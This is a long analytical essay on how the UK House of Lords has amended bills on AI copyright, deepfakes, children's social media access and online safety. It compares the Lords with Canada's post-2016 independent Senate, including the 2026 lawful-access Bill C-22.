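This estimate is crude because it applies figures from 2005–12 to a different government, and figures for both houses to the Lords alone. Not all 1,240 minor amendments corrected bad drafting. Some were consequential amendments, which adjust other clauses to fit a change, and that change may itself have been a concession to peers. Correcting drafting errors is also useful work. Still, the number of times peers improved policy is more likely to be in the hundreds than the 2,000 that readers would probably assume from the total number of changes.

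The 11,000 tabled amendments are an even weaker measure, because the number tabled seems to depend at least as much on how divisive a bill is as on how many flaws it has. *The assisted dying bill* (England, 2025) found that peers had tabled 1,071 amendments to that 51-page bill within a week of its first committee sitting, about 21 per page. The 251-page Data (Use and Access) Bill attracted 258.

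### Does a reliable second stage encourage careless bills?

If ministers table most of the amendments that the Lords passes, why did they not get their bills right in the first place? A critic of the Lords might answer that both ministers and MPs count on peers to tidy them up.

Some evidence for this objection comes from the chamber's defenders. Forsyth complained that bills "regularly and routinely" reach the Lords half-formed, with large sections that MPs have not debated. Forsyth was arguing for keeping the Lords, but one would also expect to see this if MPs had come to rely on it. PSA Parliaments (2017), an academic blog, compared the first and final texts of government bills in three sessions and concluded that legislators often have to assess radically changed text as a bill proceeds.

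Russell learned that departments may hold concessions in reserve for peers, which sometimes means refusing them when MPs raise the same points earlier. In these cases, the prospect of scrutiny in the Lords directly weakens scrutiny in the Commons. Ministers can also use the Lords to add material late. *Broken record* (Paterson, 2022) describes how the government added new criminal offences to a policing bill at Lords report stage, after MPs had finished their main scrutiny. The government did much the same with the AI clause in its cyber security bill.

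A defender of the Lords can reply that peers didn't cause thin scrutiny in the Commons. Governments control the timetable there and instruct their MPs how to vote, and would do both without the Lords. A department that expects a rough reception from peers also has a reason to prepare more carefully. But in 2021–22, when the government suffered a record number of defeats in the Lords, Baroness Smith, Labour's leader there, was still complaining of "mega-bills" so badly drafted that peers could see glaring problems. Opposition leaders often make such complaints, but it's hard to argue that fear of the Lords had led to well-drafted bills.

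Scotland's parliament has only one chamber. In a 2005 study of Scottish government bills, Shephard and Cairney found that it agreed an average of more than 100 ministerial amendments per bill, compared with about 70 in the 12-bill Westminster sample. The bills differed, so the comparison does not prove that a second chamber improves drafting. But it suggests that governments rewrite their own bills heavily whether or not they have a second chamber to rely on. The objection is therefore stronger as a complaint about how ministers treat the Commons than as an explanation of poor drafting.

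### What peers know and who takes part

Defenders of the Lords usually say that its members know things MPs do not. McFall mentions lawyers, judges, scientists, doctors, artists and diplomats. The Electoral Reform Society, which campaigns for an elected chamber, responded to a round of appointments in 2020 by saying that the House was full of former MPs and party activists and had too few people from the health sector. Both descriptions can be true of a chamber with about 800 members. The appointments commission has chosen only 78 non-party members since 2000, and just 19 of those since 2012, when the prime minister asked it to keep to two a year. Few specialists have therefore entered by this route while modern AI was developing.

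Defenders of the Lords also tend to name distinguished individuals instead of counting them, which leaves it unclear how many peers have worked in computing, let alone AI. Forsyth mentioned the technology entrepreneur Martha Lane-Fox, and Baroness Kidron, a film director who campaigned for provisions on AI and copyright. They know about online business, the creative industries and how technology affects its users, but that knowledge would not equip someone to judge whether a developer's safety tests were any good. Forsyth evidently sees a gap here, having suggested that an independent body could recruit experts on subjects such as AI and autonomous weaponry.

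Knowledge can also go out of date. The average peer was 70 in 2019, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *Position on August 2020 Lords Appointments*. Age matters less in constitutional law than in machine learning, where someone who retired ten years ago would have left before large language models existed. Some peers keep working, and McFall cites Baroness Finlay, who still oversaw palliative care at a cancer centre. For everyone else, good staff may help more than a distinguished career. The Campaign for Science and Engineering recommended in *House of Lords Reform and Expertise* that peers employ more people with scientific backgrounds, rather than mostly political ones. It also wanted compulsory training in science and technology for new members.

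Expert peers can improve a bill only if they attend, and many peers rarely do. Figures reported by Paterson show that more than 100 peers attended fewer than 10 times in the 2021–22 session, and 13 came only once. The figures do not show how many of these peers were specialists. But Russell found that Crossbenchers, who include many of the specialists, seldom decided votes, because few of them turned up and those who did often disagreed. Only 12 of the government's 283 defeats between 1999 and 2005 happened when the Liberal Democrats voted with it.

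Specialists may have more effect through what they say in debate. Russell and Gover found that Crossbenchers rarely lead the opposition to a bill, but that their presence makes ministers answer with evidence instead of appeals to party loyalty. Finlay, however, led the successful resistance to abolishing the office of Chief Coroner. Parties also seek out respected Crossbenchers to co-sign amendments. One Conservative told the researchers that the trick was to have four names on an amendment, one from each main party and one Crossbencher. This fits the strand figures, in which Crossbenchers acting alone succeeded at about the same rate as opposition backbenchers, while mixed groups did noticeably better.

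Peers with relevant experience can also have a stake in the bills they review. A Conservative article on PoliticsHome quotes Lord Wolfson, a peer and the chief executive of the clothing chain Next, thanking the Lords for defending British business after the government agreed that a new employment right should start after six months in a job rather than on the first day. Wolfson knows a great deal about hiring, but an employee dismissed after three months also has relevant knowledge. An AI executive in the Lords would similarly have both expertise and a stake in a bill on AI.

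Select committees make up for some of the chamber's lack of technical knowledge, because they can question specialists who would not want a peerage. The House set up a temporary committee on AI, which reported in 2018, and another on AI in weapon systems, which reported in 2023. Its permanent Communications and Digital Committee published a report on large language models in 2024. Forsyth called the 2018 recommendations on regulation far-sighted because they came four years before ChatGPT. They did anticipate the subject, but the committee also advised that blanket AI-specific regulation would be inappropriate at that stage, so a government that did not want to legislate soon could also cite the report.

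Committee reports can change legislation. In the 12-bill study, 117 substantive government amendments responded to Parliament, and Russell traced at least 50 of them partly to select committees of one house or the other. Russell and colleagues found 47 strands in which a government amendment followed a committee's recommendation, but ministers acted without further prompting in only 13. In the other 34, a peer or MP had to table an amendment pressing the committee's case, which is possible only when there is a suitable bill to amend.

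## How has the House of Lords handled bills on data, AI and online harm?

Peers who wanted rules on AI in 2025 had no AI bill to amend, so they used the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which the government had introduced in the Lords in October 2024. The bill covered schemes for sharing customers' data between companies, digital identity checks, and bereaved families' access to data, but not the material that developers use to train AI models. This training material became the main dispute over the bill, and the government lost four votes on it during the month in which the bill passed back and forth between the two Houses.

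### Copyright and the Data (Use and Access) Act

A generative AI model learns from billions of texts, images and recordings, many of them under copyright. In December 2024 the government began a consultation on when developers should need permission to use such works. The government preferred a copyright exception that would let developers train on any work unless the owner had opted out. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Unfinished works* (2026), the creative industries objected strongly, partly because there was no agreed technical way to opt out.

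Baroness Kidron's main demand was for disclosure. Developers would have to reveal which copyright works they had used, because owners cannot enforce the law against copying they cannot detect. "What you cannot see, you cannot enforce" became Kidron's slogan, according to the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit organisation. Peers first added disclosure rules to the bill on 28 January 2025, by 145 votes to 126. MPs took them out, and peers then voted four times to put a version of them back:

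| Date (2025) | For disclosure | Against | Majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 May | 272 | 125 | 147 |
| 19 May | 287 | 118 | 169 |
| 2 June | 242 | 116 | 126 |
| 4 June | 221 | 116 | 105 |

The Conservative peer Lord Dobbs pointed out that the government's vote had fallen from 125 to 116. But support for disclosure fell much further, from 287 votes in the second round to 221 in the fourth. Some peers who disliked the government's policy also thought the elected house should prevail. Lord Knight, a Labour peer, said the government had handled the issue appallingly but voted with it on constitutional grounds.

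MPs rejected the first of these versions on 14 May, citing financial privilege, because new regulations would cost public money to enforce. Peers eventually tried to get round this by changing who would enforce the rules. On 11 June the composer Lord Berkeley of Knighton proposed putting the disclosure duty into the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which copyright owners enforce by going to court themselves. Berkeley said this respected the financial primacy of the Commons, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary debates. The change might have met the procedural objection, but a novelist would have had to sue a large AI company to benefit. Financial privilege may lead peers to propose rules without a regulator even where a regulator would work better.

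Ministers also warned that peers could "collapse" the bill. Because it had started in the Lords, the government could not have used the Parliament Acts to pass it after double insistence. Its provisions for bereaved families and new offences on deepfake intimate images would have been lost. Kidron replied that the choice lay with MPs, who could accept the amendment, offer an alternative or let the bill fall. Peers also kept the bill alive by repeatedly proposing new wording. Such long exchanges are unusual, but the Open Data Institute counts 14 bills since 1997 that started in the Lords and needed at least three rounds.

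By 11 June the threat had mostly gone. Baroness Jones, the minister, said that if peers won again, the government would offer another alternative but its position would not change. The Conservative front bench did not want to prolong the dispute, and Kidron did not intend to vote. Berkeley withdrew the amendment, partly to spare Labour peers who felt torn.

By then the Lords had spent nearly 44 hours on the bill, including nine and a half on those four rounds, according to the government's chief whip. Peers won a promise of an economic impact assessment and a report on AI and copyright within nine months, instead of the twelve ministers had first offered. The report had to cover enforcement and AI systems developed abroad, and ministers had to publish a progress statement after six months. But Jones said the final text was the same as one the government had already tabled in the Lords. The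 last round or two therefore added nothing to the Act, although ministers promised a cross-party working group of parliamentarians.

Lord Forsyth, who has since become Lord Speaker, asked why the government would not at least take a power to act later, although peers more often complain that ministers take too many delegated powers. Jones answered that the existing powers were sufficient.

Part of the peers' case was about formal quality, since a right that nobody can enforce does not do what its drafters intended. How much cost to impose on AI developers for the benefit of writers and musicians was a political question, and peers knew a lot about one side of it. In the debate on 11 June, Berkeley spoke as a composer, Dobbs had written *House of Cards*, Lord Freyberg was an artist and Lord Clement-Jones chaired a society that collects royalties for authors. Kidron had consulted AI academics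 and people working at Google and Meta. But only the minister defended the government's approach, and several of the most knowledgeable speakers belonged to professions that stood to gain from stronger copyright.

### What came of the promised reports

The government kept to the timetable. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, its progress statement described three round-table meetings and four expert working groups, one of which was considering what legal transparency duties could include. On 6 March 2026 the Lords Communications and Digital Committee tried to influence the result by recommending that the government rule out the opt-out exception and make transparency mandatory, LexBlog reports.

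The UK government published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* on 18 March 2026, the last day of the nine months the Act had allowed from 19 June 2025. Most of the 11,520 responses to the consultation had opposed the opt-out exception, and the government no longer preferred it but did not choose another option. It said it had only limited evidence of how copyright affects AI development in Britain, and would not reform copyright law until it was confident that the changes would work. On transparency, it proposed to develop best practice with industry and monitor what other countries did.

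The accompanying impact assessment, the UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gave an "illustration" of likely costs and benefits and listed areas that needed more evidence. Peers had asked for a law, but the government explained at length why it was not ready to make one. The technology trade body techUK complained in *A reset, not a retreat, on AI copyright* (2026) that the government had "effectively parked" the question of using works as training data.

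Little changed over the following months. In August the government told supporters of Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* that it was still considering a statutory duty to disclose. By October the chair of the Commons culture committee, Dame Caroline Dinenage, had written to ask which minister was responsible for the subject. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), also asked when the government would begin the consultation it had planned for the summer on digital replicas of people's voices and faces.

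The government's retreat from the opt-out exception mattered to creators, but the Lords' share in it is hard to judge. The consultation had closed before ping-pong began, and most respondents opposed the exception. More than 400 well-known creators had written to the prime minister. In June 2025 Jones was already telling peers that the government recognised concerns about its preferred option. Peers kept the dispute in the news and gave opponents a bill on which to press their case. Their clearest achievement was the statutory deadline, without which the government might have taken much longer to announce its change of position.

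### The deepfake offences

Peers did get a smaller change into the Data Act. In 2024 the Conservative peer Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge introduced a bill to criminalise making sexually explicit deepfakes, which are fake images that appear to show a real person. Sharing such images without consent was already an offence, but making them was not. Owen, who had worked with victims and campaigners, wanted the offence to depend on consent, so prosecutors would not have to prove the maker meant to cause distress.

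The offence in the Data Act takes that form. It applies when someone intentionally creates such an image of an adult without the adult's consent or a reasonable belief that the adult has consented. A companion offence covers asking someone else to create one. Whether to require proof of a motive is a technical drafting choice that can decide whether a prosecution succeeds.

Conditions were much better for Owen than for Kidron. Labour's manifesto had promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, the change cost the government little, and no large industry defended the practice. Even so, the offences did not take effect until early 2026, after users of the chatbot Grok had produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women.

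Parliament later targeted companies as well as users. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime to make or supply "nudification" tools and requires platforms to take down intimate images within 48 hours if the person shown did not consent (Lewis Silkin, *UK government commits to introducing social media restrictions for children*, 2026).

### Children's access to social media

In 2026 peers used a bill about schools and child protection to force a decision on social media. Lord Nash, a Conservative former schools minister, proposed an amendment to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill that would keep under-16s off social media, and the Lords passed it on 21 January. MPs rejected it. The government instead proposed letting ministers make regulations to restrict children's access to online services or to particular features, such as contact from strangers. Ministers would choose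 the age and the services, and the word "may" in the clause left them free not to act. They would also have to report on progress within six months, a requirement that Nash said committed them to nothing.

The power was also broad because it allowed regulations to amend or repeal Acts of Parliament where this was a consequence of the new rules. The text of the clause appears in the debate of 20 April in Parallel Parliament's *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Bill* (2026). Lawyers call this a Henry VIII power, after the king, who could legislate by proclamation. Lord Mohammed, a Liberal Democrat, worried about what a later government might do with it.

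Nash therefore stopped insisting on the original amendment and proposed changes to the government's clause. Under his changes, ministers would have to use the power to keep under-16s off certain services or features, with draft regulations within eight months and rules in force within a year. After two years, new regulations could no longer amend Acts. Peers agreed to the changes by 284 votes to 158 on 20 April.

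The division list, UK Parliament's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill* (2026), shows how much the vote depended on party. The 284 peers who voted for Nash's amendment included 170 Conservatives, 54 Liberal Democrats and only 3 Labour peers, while 147 of the 158 who voted against it were Labour. Crossbenchers backed it by 39 to 5, but it would have passed without their votes. Without the Conservatives, it would have lost by 114 to 158. Medical peers voted on both sides. Baroness Cass, a Crossbench paediatrician, supported the amendment, and Lord Winston, a Labour fertility specialist, opposed it.

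On 22 April MPs rejected Nash's changes by 260 votes to 161, as Valerie Vaz MP's *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Bill* (2026) records. The main amendment also engaged the Commons' financial privilege. Peers held out in a third round on 27 April, although the minister said the Conservative leader in the Lords usually thought the unelected house should have given way by then. That evening MPs backed a government compromise by 272 votes to 64, according to Digital Watch's *UK House of Commons backs amendments in lieu on Children’s Wellbeing Bill*. The Lords accepted it the next day. A Liberal Democrat proposal for a faster timetable and an early review of enforcement failed by 91 votes to 181, because the Conservatives no longer wanted to continue the dispute.

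Under the final text, ministers must use the power and take account of design features that affect how much children use a service. They must report on progress within three months and lay draft regulations before Parliament within a further twelve. If they miss that deadline, they must explain why and then have six more months. Critics calculated that these periods total 21 months, which would run to January 2028, though ministers said they hoped to act by the end of 2026.

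Nash told peers that the government's commitment was "exactly what my amendment would have achieved". The law firm Wiggin's *Social Media for Under 16s* described the attempts to introduce a ban as unsuccessful. The two accounts differ partly over what counts as the commitment. In the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament (2026), the minister, Baroness Smith of Malvern, clearly promised to impose some form of age or functionality restrictions for under-16s whatever the consultation found. But the Act requires only the provision that the minister "considers appropriate" and does not set the age at 16, so a later minister could probably comply with much milder rules.

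Peers got much of the popular policy, but the two-year limit on amending Acts, a constitutional safeguard, did not survive at all. People often expect a revising chamber to secure limits on delegated powers, because such limits affect how government works under any party and rarely win votes.

### Was this evidence or a popular policy?

Peers on both sides brought evidence to the debate. Nash cited internal company documents from two American court cases, and said some children in Australia had kept their accounts despite the age limit because companies were not doing enough to enforce it. Baroness Fox, who opposed a ban, said children there had moved to unregulated sites. She also quoted the psychologist Lucy Foulkes, who thinks the data do not support blaming social media for young people's wider problems. But a debate in the Lords has no stage at which anyone must reconcile such claims,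 and peers voted mostly with their parties.

The policy also seems to have come before the evidence. Peers first voted for restrictions in January, before the government's consultation opened on 2 March. In UK Parliament's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill*, the original amendment gave the country's chief medical officers twelve months to prepare advice on children's use of social media. Ministers had the same twelve months to make the regulations, so they might have had to act before seeing the advice. Nash's later version was better in this respect because it required ministers to take into account advice from experts such as doctors and the communications regulator, Ofcom.

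Two of the peers with most experience of child safety online doubted that age limits were the best approach. Kidron wanted to keep unfit companies away from children rather than keep children off the internet, and warned that the amendments would give Ofcom more duties without the powers to enforce them. Baroness Harding compared the problem to toys, which manufacturers must make safe before selling. Both still voted for Nash's amendment. Kidron had separately proposed a complaints route for families, court orders for children in immediate danger and personal liability for senior executives, but the government rejected all three.

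The campaign was therefore mainly a popular policy choice with some evidence behind it. A second chamber can still reasonably tell ministers that they are moving too slowly, and Nash worked closely with 27 bereaved parents whose experience deserved to be heard. But the vote does not show that peers knew anything about social media that MPs did not.

It probably did change what the government was prepared to promise. Westminster Brief's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill* quotes an opposition MP who recalled the government saying, at the start of the bill, that it was not looking at a ban. The MP gave Nash much of the credit for the change. Smith said that peers' arguments had "materially shaped" the government's approach. The American court cases and similar moves in other countries may have mattered too. Peers' influence is easier to see in the wording, where "may" became "must" and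 the timetable became shorter.

The government also treated this consultation differently from the one on copyright. In June 2025 Jones refused to legislate on disclosure, arguing that good government does not prejudge a consultation, although that consultation had closed more than three months earlier. In April 2026 ministers promised restrictions while their consultation was still open. Fox asked whether this made the exercise pointless, and Smith replied that ministers had only ever been consulting on how to act. Parents far outnumber professional writers and musicians, which probably explains the difference better than the strength of the evidence does.

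### What peers changed in the Online Safety Act

Several of the peers in these disputes had worked together on the Online Safety Act 2023, which makes online services responsible for reducing illegal content and protecting children. Lord Russell of Liverpool said the group was known as the "tech team". Some had sat on a joint committee that examined the draft bill in 2021, and Kidron had founded a children's digital rights charity, 5Rights. They had years of relevant experience, mostly in policy and campaigning.

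The government made substantial changes in the Lords after pressure from this group. Pornography sites would have to use "highly effective" age checks, a political decision that came with a technical standard. Ofcom also gained powers to obtain information from platforms for coroners investigating the death of a child. Bereaved families had told peers how they struggled to get this information, a practical problem that ministers had not dealt with.

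One amendment changed a single word. The Act reserves extra duties for a top category of services, and the bill told ministers to define this category by a service's number of users and its features. Baroness Morgan of Cotes proposed changing "and" to "or", so that a small site with dangerous features could qualify. The government lost the vote in July 2023 and then accepted the change. But the regulations that ministers made in 2025, following Ofcom's advice, still required every service in that category to have more than seven million UK users. The amendment allowed ministers to include small sites but didn't require it, so they could still set a minimum number of users, as the original wording would have required. An amendment to an AI bill could fail in the same way if it let ministers decide later which models were covered.

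Peers made less difference to the bill's hardest technical question, whether Ofcom could make encrypted messaging services scan for child abuse images without weakening everyone's privacy. The power to require scanning stayed in the bill. The minister, Lord Parkinson, assured peers that Ofcom could use it only where technically feasible, which left the dispute over feasibility unresolved.

By 2026 some of the peers who had strengthened the Act's text were not convinced that it had made children much safer. Harding feared that 15 years of work on child safety had been "safety theatre". Kidron said that when a chatbot manipulates or threatens a child, the police will not take the complaint because there is no human perpetrator, and that Ofcom has no role in cases of self-harm that fall short of a crime. The Act's own review cannot begin until two years after the last of its main duties takes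 effect. Smith answered that Ofcom already had about 100 enforcement investigations under way.

### Lord Holmes's AI bill

Peers can also write their own bills. In November 2023 Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative who had served on the Lords' temporary AI committee, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill. It would have created an AI Authority to co-ordinate existing regulators and look for gaps between them. It would also have required businesses that developed or used AI to appoint a responsible officer, and anyone training a model to give the authority a record of the third-party data and intellectual property they used. Kidron later fought for a similar disclosure duty.

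The Lords passed the bill on 10 May 2024. It reached the Commons but fell two weeks later, when Parliament closed for the general election. The bill also faced a Conservative government that preferred to rely on existing regulators, and a peer's bill has little chance in the Commons unless ministers give it time. A new authority would also have needed public money, which only the government can propose to spend. Holmes reintroduced the bill in March 2025, under Labour, but it had not become law when the session ended in April 2026.

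No part of the bill became law. It did give peers and outside groups a text to debate, and such a debate can clarify the political choice between a central authority and separate regulators. But peers had little leverage because the government did not need the bill. Owen's deepfake bill did not become law either, but its main idea did, because ministers already shared its aim and a suitable government bill followed.

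The Lords has not given AI a regular place in its timetable. In October 2026 the Labour peer Lord Nagaraju asked whether the House would try a recurring question on the subject. The published answer, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), said the procedure committee had no such plans and thought existing questions and statements were flexible enough. A month earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had found that no single body co-ordinates AI regulation in Britain, nearly three years after Holmes proposed one.

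## What changed when Canada began appointing independent senators?

British peers mostly voted with their parties on children's access to social media, even though voters could not remove them. In Canada, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau tried to loosen the tie between appointed members and parties. From 2016 he changed how senators were chosen but did not change the Senate's powers, so comparing the chamber before and after gives some idea of how independence from parties affects the scrutiny of bills.

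### Half a chamber in four years

Trudeau first expelled Liberal senators from the party's caucus, the private meeting where its parliamentarians discuss policy, in January 2014, when he led the third party in the Commons. After winning the 2015 election, he set up the Independent Advisory Board for Senate Appointments. The board has three permanent federal members, and two more join from whichever province has a vacancy. People apply for Senate seats, and the board picks five candidates for each vacancy from the applicants.

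This modest design owes much to a court ruling. Stephen Harper's Conservative government had wanted consultative elections and term limits for senators, but in 2014 the Supreme Court held that such changes needed the consent of seven provinces with at least half the population, as Thomas (2019) explains in *Moving Toward a New and Improved Senate*. An advisory board needs no province's consent because the prime minister still makes the final choice. For the same reason, a prime minister can stop using it. Mark Carney, who succeeded Trudeau in March 2025, inherited the board, but the constitution does not oblige him or his successors to choose from its lists. Thomas thought in 2019 that a return to the old partisan Senate was still possible, though becoming less likely.

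The change was abrupt because Harper had stopped filling vacancies. Trudeau found 23 of the 105 seats empty, and another 29 became vacant over the next four years. By the 2019 election he had appointed 50 senators, according to Heard, and 16 sitting Conservatives and Liberals had left their party groups to sit as independents. Most of the newcomers joined the Independent Senators Group, which had a majority by October 2018. The group shares research and committee places among its members but does not tell them how to vote.

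### How much more did senators amend?

Heard and McCallion both found a steep rise in the share of government bills that the Senate amended, but they calculated that share from different totals. In this table, Heard's figures for the earlier period combine the 12 sessions from 1997 to 2015.

| Which bills | Before the reform | 2015–19 | 2019–21 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heard: government bills from the Commons that passed the Senate | 34 of 472 (7%) | 29 of 83 (35%) | – |
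| Heard: the same, without appropriation bills | 34 of 396 (9%) | 29 of 65 (45%) | – |
| McCallion: all government bills that became law | 8 of 122 (7%), 2011–15 only | 31 of 88 (35%) | 2 of 31 (6%) |

Heard's 45% excludes appropriation bills, which senators treat as unamendable. McCallion includes them and also counts government bills that started in the Senate. This matters most for 2011–15, when Heard finds one amended bill and McCallion finds eight, which implies that about seven of the eight started in the Senate. Amending those bills does not challenge anything MPs have already agreed, so Heard's measure is better for assessing a revising chamber. It also shows the larger jump. Under Harper's majority government, 1 of 83 amendable bills was amended, compared with 29 of 65 under Trudeau's.

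However, comparison with Harper's Senate makes the independent Senate look unusually active, because Harper's Conservative majority was under strict party discipline and changed almost nothing. Over the longer period from 1997 to 2015, the amendment rate for a single session was usually between 5% and 17%, and it reached 20% once. Between 1867 and 1960, senators amended about 20% of Commons bills, according to a study by Mackay that McCallion cites. Prime ministers were openly appointing party loyalists in those years, so partisan appointment does not always produce a passive chamber.

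The fall to 2 bills in 31 after 2019 weakens the case that the reform changed the Senate permanently. McCallion attributes the fall to the pandemic, which severely restricted committee meetings and so gave senators fewer chances to propose amendments. This explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for a large effect still comes mainly from one parliament.

Senators passed 495 amendments in the 2015–19 parliament, up from 11 in 2011–15. They proposed 640, up from 111. Of the 11 passed in the earlier parliament, 8 came from the government's own side. Of the 495, the government's representatives in the Senate moved 37, and senators sponsoring government bills moved another 99, often at ministers' request. Other senators moved the remaining 359, compared with 3 in the earlier parliament.

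McCallion found that MPs accepted at least some Senate amendments on 22 of 28 Commons bills, rejected some on 18 and rewrote some on 14. Senators then nearly always gave way. McCallion reports that they never insisted on an amendment, but Heard records one exception, a transport bill on which MPs accepted three amendments, modified three and rejected six. Senators insisted on two of the six, MPs rejected them again, and the Senate backed down. The exchange took 54 days.

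The extra scrutiny slowed bills down. Government bills took an average of 96 days to pass the Senate in 2015–19, up from 42 previously. The Commons also caused delays. Senators passed a bill on labour relations in the public service, with amendments, in 22 days, and the Commons then took 330 days to respond.

### Did the appointments cause the change?

A new party had also taken office in 2015 with a different programme, and its bills might have attracted more amendments from any Senate. The rise in amendments during the parliament counts against this as a full explanation. Senators amended 7 of 24 amendable bills in 2016 and 2017 (29%) and 22 of 41 in 2018 and 2019 (54%), according to Heard's yearly figures. The government and the Senate's powers stayed the same throughout, while the share of independent senators kept growing. However, governments may leave their more contentious bills until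 later in a parliament, which would explain some of the rise.

Partisan opposition does not explain the rise very well either. Between 2006 and 2009, a Conservative government faced a Liberal-majority Senate that had strong political reasons to oppose it. That Senate amended between 8% and 17% of amendable bills in each session. Later, independent senators amended far more, even though they were on better terms with the government.

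Some former members of government caucuses gave McCallion a less flattering explanation, that senators had no more influence than before and had only started using it in public. McCallion interviewed 23 current and former senators in 2019, including nine who had sat in a government caucus. Five of the nine said they used to criticise bills in caucus before the bills reached the Senate. Three would neither confirm nor deny this, and one former member of the Conservative caucus said dissent was unwelcome.

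Even if the five are right, the loss of this private channel cannot explain why more opposition amendments passed, because opposition senators had no access to the government's caucus before or after the reform. Liberal senators in opposition passed 3 of the 103 amendments they moved in 2011–15 (3%), while Conservatives in opposition passed 165 of 267 in 2015–19 (62%). The rate rose because the rest of the chamber had become willing to vote for opposition ideas. This is about the clearest evidence available that members without a party whip judge amendments differently.

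The new senators also amended bills more often when MPs had had less time to examine them. Trudeau's government used time allocation motions, which limit debate in the Commons, on 46 of the 84 bills it sent to the Senate. Senators amended half of those 46, and 6 of the 20 other bills that they could amend. Heard interprets this as a check on the government's control of the Commons. It could equally be that divisive bills attract both time limits and amendments. The pattern also predates the reform. Between 1997 and 2004, a Liberal-controlled Senate amended 19% of time-limited bills and 9% of others.

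### Party sympathies and lobbyists

Conservatives never accepted that the new senators were independent. Heard checked the 50 appointees against records of donations and candidacies and found that 16 of them, or 32%, had clear Liberal ties. (The paper's abstract puts it at over a third.) Three had links only to other parties. The proportion with Liberal ties rose over time, and none of the 2018–19 appointees had ties only to the opposition. A CBC investigation in 2024 found Liberal connections among 8 of the 12 most recent appointees, as reported by de Paiva and Malloy (2025), in *What Do Senate Committees Tell Us About the Post-2016 Senate?*

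These party ties are still much weaker than those in the old Senate, where nearly everyone arrived as a party member. But donations are a poor measure of political sympathy, because someone who has never given money to the Liberals may agree with them on most things. A prime minister who chooses one name from five can favour such people without appointing any donors.

The voting record seems to support the Conservatives. VandenBeukel, Cochrane and Godbout found that party discipline declined after the reform, but independents were still the senators most likely to vote with the government. Heard cites a *Hill Times* analysis which found that Trudeau's appointees in the Independent Senators Group voted with the government's representative 86% of the time, compared with 79% for senators who still called themselves Liberals.

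These senators often supported the government, yet they amended nearly half its bills. Much of the explanation is that the Senate makes most of its decisions by voice vote, which leaves no record of who was on which side. Heard found no recorded vote on any amendment for 15 of the 29 amended bills. The recorded votes also include final votes on whole bills, which senators can support even after pressing hard for amendments. One independent told McCallion that colleagues sometimes voted for bills they disliked because the Conservatives would all vote against, and they did not want to defeat a government bill by accident. Heard also found only a weak correlation (0.21) between appointees' Liberal ties and voting with the government. It was not statistically significant, though the sample of 50 people was small.

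The amendments and votes cannot show what these senators would do under a Conservative government. De Paiva and Malloy describe two views. Most new senators say they offer advice and then defer to the elected house, whoever governs. Most Conservatives think the new senators defer because they agree with the Liberals, and would resist a Conservative programme. Both views fit the record so far, because the Liberals have governed since 2015. This gap matters for AI bills because a review body that is strict with one party's proposals and lenient with another's would not provide the independent second opinion that justifies having it.

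Weaker parties also left more room for lobbyists, because a party whip limits what lobbyists can achieve with individual members. Bridgman found that lobbyists concentrate on independent senators. Heard's figures show that registered lobbyists reported fewer than 500 contacts with senators a year between 2011 and 2016, and 1,503 in 2018–19. Amendments increased over the same period, but nobody has shown that one caused the other. McCallion suggests testing whether senators who meet more lobbyists propose more amendments. Voice votes make such influence hard to trace, because an outsider can see that a company met a senator but usually not how the senator then voted. Canada did not require senators to record more of their votes when it began appointing independents.

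### Streaming and news

McCallion's count ends in 2021, but two internet laws from 2023 give a sense of how the independent Senate behaved afterwards. The Online Streaming Act (Bill C-11) brought services such as Netflix and YouTube under the broadcasting regulator. Senators returned it to the Commons in February 2023 with 26 amendments. The government accepted most of them but rejected the one that mattered most to the bill's critics, which would have narrowed the regulator's power over material that ordinary users upload. Senators accepted the government's version that April.

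The Online News Act (Bill C-18) required the largest platforms to negotiate payments to news publishers. Senators made about a dozen amendments, and the government again accepted most. Meta had warned during the bill's passage that it would remove news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada, and it did so in August 2023. The Senate's changes left the basic scheme alone and did nothing about this risk, the largest practical one in the law. Senators may have thought the risk was worth taking, or that MPs should judge it. On both bills, the Senate improved details and deferred to the government on the main dispute.

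### Bill C-22 in the Commons

Bill C-22, a 2026 bill on "lawful access", shows in much more detail how the two houses divide the work. Lawful access is the power of police and intelligence agencies to obtain communications data. The government said it needed new powers against online fraud and sex crimes because the existing law dated from the era of telephone wiretaps, according to Reevely (2026), in *Senators vote to rein in the Liberals' lawful-access bill*. It had dropped an earlier attempt, part of a border-security bill, and introduced the narrower C-22 on 12 March 2026.

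According to the Parliament of Canada's official summary (2026), Part 1 would make it easier for investigators to find out who holds an account and to request data from foreign companies. Part 2, which was more controversial, would let the government require digital services to build in a way for investigators to get access, and to keep metadata about all their users. Metadata are records such as who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. Technology companies objected that stored records and built-in access would attract criminals and foreign spies. The messaging service Signal said it would leave Canada rather than weaken its security.

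The Commons committee dealt with all this quickly. Rhonda Kirkland, a Conservative member, said it heard 48 witnesses in just over eight hours, or about ten minutes each. On 16 June the committee spent eight and a half hours on amendments and voted on only two or three. The government then passed a motion that barred new amendments and kept the committee sitting until it had finished (Riehl, 2026, *Liberals limit debate on C-22 to rush legislation forward*). When members met again at 10.45 the next evening, they had 30 minutes left for debate. After that they had to vote on nearly 100 amendments without discussing them.

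Each side blamed the other, and the transcript (House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Safety and National Security, *Evidence*, 2026) partly supports both. Anthony Housefather, a Liberal, said that committees usually get through about six amendments an hour and that this one could easily have covered the whole package the night before. The opposition had clearly been stalling. But at Housefather's rate, eight and a half hours would have been enough for only about 50 amendments, half the package. Even a co-operative committee would have needed another long evening, which the government did not allow.

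The committee reported the bill on the morning of 18 June. MPs then completed report stage and third reading within a minute of each other, according to the times in Parliament's record.

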